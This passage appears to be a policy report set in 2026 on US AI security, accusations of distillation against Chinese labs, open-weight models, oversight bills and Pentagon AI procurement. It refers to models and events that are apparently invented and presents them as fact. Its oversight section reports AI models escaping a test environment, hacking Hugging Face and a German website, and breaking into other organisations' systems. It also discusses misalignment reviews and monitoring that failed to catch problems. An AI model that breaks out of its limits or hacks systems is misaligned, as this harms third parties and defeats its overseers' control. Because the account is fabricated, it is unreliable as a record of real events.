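- **Answers:** the American lab starts selling access after one month, and the Chinese lab needs three more to collect answers and train on them. A perfect copy would leave a lead of four months. An imperfect one, only as good as a model the American lab had four months earlier, would leave eight.
- **Methods:** the Chinese lab learns everything the American lab discovered in the past year but gets no extra compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods have tripled effective compute each year while the compute itself has grown fivefold. By that measure, methods account for about 40% of a year's progress, or five months of the lead.

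| What leaks | Lead that remains | Advantage at 1 doubling a year | Advantage at 10 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 2 | 1,024 |
| Answers, for an imperfect copy | 8 months | 1.6 | 102 |
| A year's methods | 7 months | 1.5 | 57 |
| Answers, for a perfect copy | 4 months | 1.3 | 10 |
| Weights | 1 month | 1.06 | 1.8 |

A rival can realistically distil a model, that is, train its own model on the first one's answers, in three months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June 2026, and by 8 September US agencies had accused the Chinese lab Moonshot of using its answers to train a model called Kimi K3. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. If a lab uses its best model for AI research for months before selling access, a rival has to steal the weights to copy the model during that time.

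A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. The United States has been acquiring nearly eight times as much new AI compute as China. If that ratio held for all their compute and American companies could run eight million copies of the model, Chinese companies could run about one million. On the explosion view, China would have about an eighth as many AI researchers, and on the diffusion view it could serve about an eighth as many users. Chip controls therefore protect part of the lead even when a lab's security fails. They offer little protection against a criminal group, which may need only a few copies to plan a cyberattack.

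A single theft also loses its value over time. By July the American lab has made six more months of progress while the Chinese lab still has January's model, and by the following January the lead is back to twelve months. To keep the lead at one month, the Chinese lab has to steal each new model. The exception is a stolen model good enough to speed up the Chinese lab's own research, which is why one theft at the wrong moment is so dangerous on the explosion view.

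### How secure the labs are

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies |

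RAND thought labs could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. These steps included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, watching for insider threats and hiring outside experts to attempt a break-in. Level 5 would take much longer. RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take five years.

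Those measures include completely isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. Another is a physical limit on how much data can leave the building, which works because the weights are large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, while the same connection could carry a few hundred ordinary answers every second. The limit does little to protect methods, which may fit into a single message.

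Five years from 2024 is 2029, and progress has been slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is only a first version of a standard for level 5. If AI fully automates AI research in 2027, level 5 security will come too late, and so would new controls on chipmaking tools. People who expect full automation that soon should put RAND's one-year measures first.

Labs do not publish their security levels. The best public estimate comes from *Security*, an undated talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few working on parts of level 4. If that guess is right, most labs could not keep out a determined state agency.

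In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said its model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, that it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

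The breach is weak evidence about the security of model weights, which a lab can keep on separate systems. It is stronger evidence about that of methods, which can leak through transcripts and messages. It is not publicly known whether any of the exposed messages discussed research. But if a startup could get into these systems within hours, a state agency probably could have too.

Stricter security would slow the labs' research. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to work in isolated, shielded buildings, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. If these measures slowed a lab by 10%, it would lose 1.2 months of progress over a year. A theft at the worst moment would erase 11 months of a twelve-month lead, so the measures would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than 11 percentage points. If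 they slowed the lab by 30%, they would have to cut the chance by about 33 points.

A company has less reason to accept this trade than the country does. The slowdown would put it behind other American labs, and it may worry more about them than about China. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, security teams at the labs are trying to improve protection without slowing development. RAND doubted that labs would take the most demanding measures unless someone asked them to. The government could reduce the problem by requiring the same security of every frontier lab, or by paying for some of it. The Action Plan proposed high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, but the models most worth stealing may be in the labs' own data centres.

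### The accusations of distillation

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

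The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, which hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Such activity is hard to spot. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already reported in February that Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

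China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reports that the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

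The ministry is right that distillation is common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, and the agencies object to the false accounts and hidden resellers as well as to the technique. Distillation also has military uses. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that the researchers had trained defence systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

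The share of China's progress that comes from distillation is much less certain. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work on AI. The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes, neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

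The dates in the agencies' account also conflict. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but their list of distilled models cannot be right for the originals.

The performance of open-weight models fits both explanations. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between a closed model reaching a score and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December, although Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. Moonshot might be ahead of Amazon because it copied Anthropic's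 models and Amazon did not, or because it had better researchers.

New defences may provide a better test of how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in October, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. If Chinese labs now fall further behind, distillation probably mattered a great deal. But the new limits on renting American chips took effect in November and could slow the same labs, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

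Labs could go further and sell their models only to customers they have checked. This would also keep out many small firms and foreign users, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose the checks stopped the imperfect copying in the worked example. At ten doublings a year, the American advantage would rise from 102 to 1,024, which would justify almost any loss of customers. At one doubling a year, the advantage would rise only from 1.6 to 2, and a fall in adoption of about a fifth would cancel the gain.

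### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models help adopters for the same reasons they help rivals. A firm can run one on its own computers, adapt it and keep its data in-house. They are also cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the best closed model on one index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a critic of Chinese AI, reached a similar conclusion in November. It found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were inexpensive, adaptable and nearly as good as the best.

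Mallaby objects that restricting American open-weight models is impractical while anyone can download Chinese ones. Users would switch, and the capabilities would still be available. The House committee wants to build an American alternative instead. Its chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. The country later spent billions of dollars removing it.

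The Trump administration has also avoided a ban on Chinese models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials have discussed making companies disclose which Chinese models they use. The officials hope this would discourage companies from relying on the models without angering industry or Beijing.

The best reply to Mallaby is that a restriction could apply only to models clearly better than anything already free to download. When Amazon released Ergo, which scored 323 on the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored 337, so Ergo gave Chinese labs little they lacked. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Publishing its weights would give every rival a better model than any they could otherwise download, and would erase its lead of about three months over the best free model. RAND's study supports this distinction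 by advising labs to consider whether similar capabilities are available elsewhere before deciding how well to protect a model.

This rule would preserve a lead and do little harm to adopters, who could still download American models as good as the best Chinese ones. But the limit would rise with each Chinese release, so it would not keep dangerous capabilities from criminals for long. It would also need separate tests for skills such as hacking, because a model with an ordinary overall score can be unusually good at one dangerous task. Mallaby's objection is therefore strong against restrictions meant to stop proliferation, which is why he wants China's cooperation, but weak against those meant to keep a few months' lead, which matter mostly to people who expect those months to be decisive.

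### What security is worth if AI spreads slowly

On the diffusion view, keeping weights secret is less urgent, but security still matters because customers have to trust AI before they will rely on it. A hospital needs to know that patients' records stay private, that nobody has tampered with the model, and that the service will be available when doctors need it. It has little reason to care whether a Chinese lab has a copy of the model. RAND's two studies focus on theft and largely leave out tampering and reliability, so a lab could reach a high level on RAND's scale without meeting the hospital's needs.

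The diffusion view therefore gives higher priority to protecting ordinary business software, such as the systems Cathedral entered, than to shielded buildings for researchers. Some measures, such as limiting access to sensitive systems and watching for unusual activity, protect both customers' data and model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider levels 1 and 2 good practice that places very little burden on a company, and think a normal company can also achieve level 3. These levels are worth having even if superintelligence is decades away. The cost of levels 4 and 5 is much harder to justify without expecting very fast progress or a model that would be dangerous in anyone else's hands.

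To counter distillation, the agencies advise labs to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could make customers trust AI less. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately use as much as they are allowed and traffic on the scale of a large business, but a hospital group that has just adopted the model could show the same signs. If the lab mistook the group for a copier, doctors would get worse answers without knowing it. Blocking the account and asking who is behind it would warn a real copier, but it would also let an honest customer clear up the mistake.

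## Government oversight of frontier labs

Government oversight covers what a lab does with its own model, whereas security measures protect the model from outsiders. Areas of oversight include how the lab tests the model, what it reports when something goes wrong, and whether it may use or release the model. In the United States, most of this oversight is voluntary or exists only in draft. California has the only state law on frontier labs already in force, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

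### Why release may be too late

Outsiders usually first examine a product when it goes on sale. On the explosion view, a model's most important use comes earlier, when the lab uses it for AI research. If a lab keeps a new model to itself for three months, the best public model is weaker by a factor of 1.2 at one doubling a year, and by a factor of 5.7 at ten doublings a year. The lab may also prefer not to release the model, because serving customers would take up chips it could use for research, and rivals could distil the model.

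Labs already use models that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time. That month OpenAI said that Astra, then also unreleased, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

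A model can also do damage while a lab is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered any of these tests.

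### The instruments

The main instruments, from weakest to strongest, give the government progressively more information and more power over a lab.

| Instrument | What the government learns | What it can then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and incident disclosure | What the lab tells it, often after the event | Warn others, investigate, penalise false or missing reports | Almost none |
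| Outside evaluation | Whether independent experts accept the lab's safety case | Publish the findings, or use other powers | Little, if the lab carries on meanwhile |
| Approval before release | Test results before the public gets the model | Block the release or attach conditions | Weeks or months for users, little for the lab's own research |
| Evaluators inside the lab | How the lab trains and uses unreleased models | Step in before the lab uses a model internally | Possible delays to research |
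| Limits on capability growth | Whether the lab is keeping to a set pace | Order it to slow down | As long as the government chooses |

### Reports and the state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose and follow those practices. Large developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is at imminent risk of death or injury. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state may share these reports with the federal government, but they are exempt from California's public records law.

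The law is partly a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

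But California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. None of these is reliable. The public learned only in September 2026, from Reuters, that OpenAI's agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). Because California keeps incident reports confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had informed the state. Whistleblowers take a personal risk. After OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, one of them said they had been dismissed for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to *Democrats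 prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. To operate a frontier model in Illinois, a developer must file a current disclosure statement and pay a fee, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028 Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. An annual audit is reasonable if models double in capability once a year, but at ten doublings a year they would be about a thousand times as capable by the next audit.

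KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could together become a national standard in practice, although the federal government may challenge some state laws under an executive order.

### What outside evaluation can establish

No law requires labs to let CAISI, the federal government's evaluator, test their models. A draft bill from June 2026 would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of the published evidence on what evaluation can achieve comes from METR rather than CAISI. METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times.

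Anthropic claimed in its August report that its models, as of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR published its assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

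This is only temporary reassurance. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the risk rises as the models improve, and on the explosion view they could improve a great deal within months. METR published its review 14 weeks after the date it covered. At ten doublings a year, models would become about six times as capable in that time.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, which suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. But they relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a less cooperative lab could have used the same rights to keep the criticism secret.

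With more access, METR reached a more worrying conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had supplied extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside evaluator with good access can therefore detect an acceleration that should prompt a government to act, though it still cannot prove that a model has no hidden aims.

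Preparing for an evaluation can also reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three of the four break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set the search had missed, which led them to the fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

### Approval before release

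Under an approval system, a lab needs the government's permission before it can release a model. Sebastian Mallaby has proposed a federal testing authority that would work this way.

David Sacks objects to what he calls "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, because he expects models to wait in long lines for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lends some support to this worry, concluding that a testing requirement has real force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

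The number of models is small, however. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released a major model every two months, they would submit 30 models a year. One team that took three weeks per test could test only 17 of them, so the queue would keep growing, but two teams could test 34. The institute thinks that government testing at this scale could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

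On the explosion view, this delay reduces the lead only slightly, because the lab can keep using the model for research while the public waits. For the same reason, requiring approval does little to stop an intelligence explosion inside the lab. The delay mainly affects adopters. If capability doubles every year, a one-month wait leaves them with a model about 6% less capable than they would otherwise have had, which is a small loss for an organisation that needs years to change how it works.

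### Evaluators inside labs and limits on growth

Inspectors who work inside a lab can see how it uses models it has not released. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes this idea from oversight of banks, nuclear plants and weapons makers. The Pentagon stations inspectors in contractors' factories to check how weapons are built, rather than waiting for one to fail. Inspectors in an AI lab could object before the lab gave a new model access to its code and experiments. But they might come to share the outlook of the people they work with, so the government would need to rotate them.

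A limit on capability growth goes further, because it restrains a lab even when nobody has found a fault in its current model. Capability is hard to measure, so a limit on what goes into research would be easier to enforce. In November 2026, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called for California to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions one way to cap self-improvement, which is to limit the share of compute that a company may use for research and development.

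Suppose a rule capped research at 30% of a lab's compute, and a lab was using 60%. Its research compute would fall by half, and the share available to customers would rise from 40% to 70%. The rule would slow frontier progress and could help adoption if customers had uses for the extra compute. It would also shorten the lead over any country without a similar limit.

### The bills in Congress

Washington became more receptive to oversight after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a shift among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. The first large proposal, the Great American AI Act, drew heavy criticism because it would have overridden many state laws. In July its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act. That version would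 still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

Trahan's revised version, outlined in November, no longer overrides stronger state laws and adds self-improvement to the catastrophic risks it covers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's terms.

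| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the lab | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay |
| When the government can block a model | If it is dangerous | Until it approves the release | If it seems unacceptably dangerous, before internal or public use | Only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk above a set threshold |
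| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Some give way |
| Main weakness | No binding federal safety standards | Approval comes only at release | Most measures start after 18 months | High threshold for action |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four known to deal directly with the pace of progress. It would let CAISI require a lab to limit the growth of its models' capabilities or of the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and its sponsors also promise civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Liability can make a lab more careful without making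 it wait for permission, but it works only if the lab survives to pay and money can repair the harm.

On the explosion view, the draft's greatest problem is that most of it may take effect too late. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most other measures would not start until July 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research before then. California may act sooner, since its governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work with the legislature in January on the report's recommendations.

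Anthropic's draft bill would let the government act only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A model that only speeds up AI research might meet none of these conditions until its successors were already dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

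None of these proposals is law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills. For now, the White House relies on its accord with the labs and on a Super Intelligence Force led by the director of national intelligence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford still think MONITOR's licensing system would largely formalise what the administration already does.

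### The case against extraordinary intervention

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose most of the stronger measures. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of three criteria it meets: it is precautionary, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal government.

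They compare controls on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Governments could partly enforce those controls because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can catch up within months. A government that insisted on stopping the spread would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on where researchers may travel. They therefore ask supporters of such controls to say in advance at what point they would stop adding restrictions.

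The history of encryption supports this warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought a way to read private messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations reversed many of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept some oversight. They rank voluntary evaluations before release low on their scale because these can give defenders time to prepare. They also count transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground between the two views of AI. They argue that governments should put resilience first if restrictions on dangerous capabilities gain only a few months.

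In early December 2026 the National Security Agency urged "immediate" upgrades to cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. Suppose network operators start replacing a vulnerable system right away and need six months to finish. If a lab published an attack at the start, the operators would be exposed for all six months. If the lab kept the attack secret and nobody else found it for eight months, they would not be exposed. If someone else found it after two months, they would be exposed for four. Secrecy and resilience work together in this case, because the delay helps only if operators use it to upgrade.

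A few months would also matter just before an intelligence explosion. Hashim and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third. If superintelligence does arrive within a year, a three-month delay would add at least a quarter to the time left for safety work.

The essay is mainly about misuse, so its second criterion fits poorly when a lab loses control of its own model. Restricting every lab because a criminal might misuse a model burdens companies for someone else's crime, but a lab is responsible if a model it is testing breaks into another company's computers. Some safety rules are also less precautionary now than they would have been in May, because of the incidents disclosed since July. A ban on fully automated research is still precautionary, because nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion.

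The third criterion counts against some forms of oversight more than others. A licensing law passed by Congress would go through the normal process of government, unlike the Trump administration's sudden limits in June on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kapoor and Narayanan have a good case against improvised restrictions, but it applies much less to rules that legislators have debated and courts can review.

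### Oversight without an intelligence explosion

Mallaby rejects the singularity but still wants regulators to be able to veto a model's release. A single model that would help someone build a biological weapon is enough to justify that power, whether the model took three months or three years to develop.

People who reject the explosion view have good reasons to support incident reports and tests before release. They have less reason to want inspectors watching a lab's internal research, and almost none to limit the growth of capabilities in general. On the explosion view, these inspections and limits matter most, since tests before release may miss the decisive period. A law could start with the measures both sides support and allow the stronger ones only after a defined warning sign, such as a measured acceleration in AI research. METR's November review suggests that evaluators can detect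 such a sign, but only if the law gives them access.

### Whether oversight costs the lead

Sacks's other objection is that a regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content. The reply is weak because labelling rules do little to slow the development of frontier models.

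Oversight of a lab's internal work could indeed significantly reduce the American advantage over China. If new rules slowed American research by 10% for a year while Chinese research continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months. Starting from the eight-month lead that Mallaby estimates, the American advantage would fall from a factor of 1.6 to 1.5 at one doubling a year, but from a factor of about 100 to 50 at ten doublings a year. People who hold the explosion view therefore have the most reason to worry about delay as well as unsafe models. The loss would be smaller if Kokotajlo is right that slower American progress also slows China's.

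Accidents also delay labs. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer while it added safeguards. If oversight delayed a lab by one week a year, preventing one two-week pause every two years would make up for the lost time. Nobody yet knows how many such incidents oversight would prevent, but governments should account for delays from accidents when they judge how much oversight would slow labs down.

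A shared rule would also help companies that want to be careful. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to slow development, but a company that keeps such a promise may fall behind one that does not. A law would bind every American lab but not Chinese ones.

Losing public trust can also slow AI. The investor Gavin Baker worries that the public's poor opinion of AI has increased opposition to data centres, which frontier labs need for research and adopters need for everyday use. Baker blames warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who replies that the industry faces a crisis of trust that marketing cannot fix. Florida has already tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

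Foreign customers have to trust the US government as well as the labs. After the limits on Fable 5, British officials began to assess how losing access to American models would affect their economy and security. Published rules would let foreign customers know in advance when Washington might cut them off and give them less reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

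## Buying and using AI in government and the armed forces

The US government buys AI from the same labs it may one day regulate. In December 2025 the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) opened GenAI.mil, a secure website where its 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. By September 2026 more than half had tried it. Civilian agencies are also buying more AI tools, but there is much less evidence that the tools have improved anyone's work.

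### From a need to a changed workflow

An agency has to take about seven steps before an AI tool changes what the agency does. It picks a task, finds the money, signs a contract, checks that the tool is secure, connects it to the right data, trains the staff and reorganises their work. The steps can overlap or come in a different order.

ChatGPT became available to most Pentagon staff more than 14 months after OpenAI won a Pentagon contract. The contract, awarded in June 2025, was for trials of frontier AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports that it was worth up to $200 million and that Google, Anthropic and the maker of Grok also won contracts. GenAI.mil opened that December with only Google's Gemini. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would be added, but JTNC,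 one of the Pentagon's networking centres, noted that the Pentagon had given no date. ChatGPT went live 203 days later, on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok, which officials had promised for "early 2026", became available the same day.

The table sets these dates beside the usual length of each step. The usual times are rough, because agencies seldom publish them.

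| Step | Usual time | ChatGPT at the Pentagon | Reforms that could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Weeks to months | Leaders told all staff to use AI | Agency AI strategies |
| Budget | About 18 months | Up to $200 million for OpenAI's trials | Cheap introductory deals, for a while |
| Contract | Weeks on existing terms, often months on new ones | June 2025 | Shared purchasing deals, standard terms |
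| Security | Several months to more than a year | Less than seven months from announcement to launch, including technical work | Shared platforms, faster reviews |
| Data | Months to years | Unclassified files at launch, classified networks planned | Few |
| Training | Months, then continuing | A task force was teaching units by mid-2026 | Mandatory access and training |
| Workflow | Often years | Officials were still mapping workflows in September 2026 | A few Pentagon projects |

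Procurement reform mostly affects the budget, contract and security steps. Suppose these take 18 months, and the work on data, training and workflow after the purchase takes another 24. Halving the 18 months would cut the total from 42 months to 33, or by about a fifth. To go much faster, an agency also has to shorten that later work.

### The reforms

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memos in April 2025. M-25-21, on how civilian agencies use AI, requires them to appoint chief AI officers, write AI strategies and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give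 those affected a way to appeal.

M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI. It encourages competition and the purchase of American products, and calls for contracts that let agencies take their data and move to another supplier. Companies may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Neither memo changes the federal budget cycle or covers national security systems.

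The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, negotiated prices for the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's use of their models for $1, and Google charged agencies 47 cents. That month GSA also launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare models from several companies. It resembles the "AI procurement toolbox" that, as CSET notes, GSA was to manage under the Action Plan. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for civilian agencies, also began prioritizing AI products.

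A price of $1 lets an agency skip the budget step, but only for a year. If the agency waits for the trial's results before requesting money, it will normally take more than another year to get any. By then its staff may have built their work around the product, which weakens the agency's position when the company proposes a full price. M-25-22's terms on moving data help with this, but staff would still have to change how they work if the agency switched products.

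The Pentagon went furthest in giving its whole workforce access to AI. In January 2026 it issued a strategy that puts speed first, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under the strategy, officials must make new models available within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took 203 days, although most of that delay should not recur once the department has approved a supplier and a platform.

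The department is also trying to change how its staff work. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining workflows in Army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. In July 2026, team members taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents.

### How many uses, and how many users

Civilian agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is a rise of 105%, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the rise at 69%. The lower figure implies about 2,130 uses in 2024, a count that probably includes entries that agencies filed late.

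Some of the growth reflects better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the rise probably came from both new uses and fuller records, and she also pointed to NASA. NASA's reported uses rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the government's total increase.

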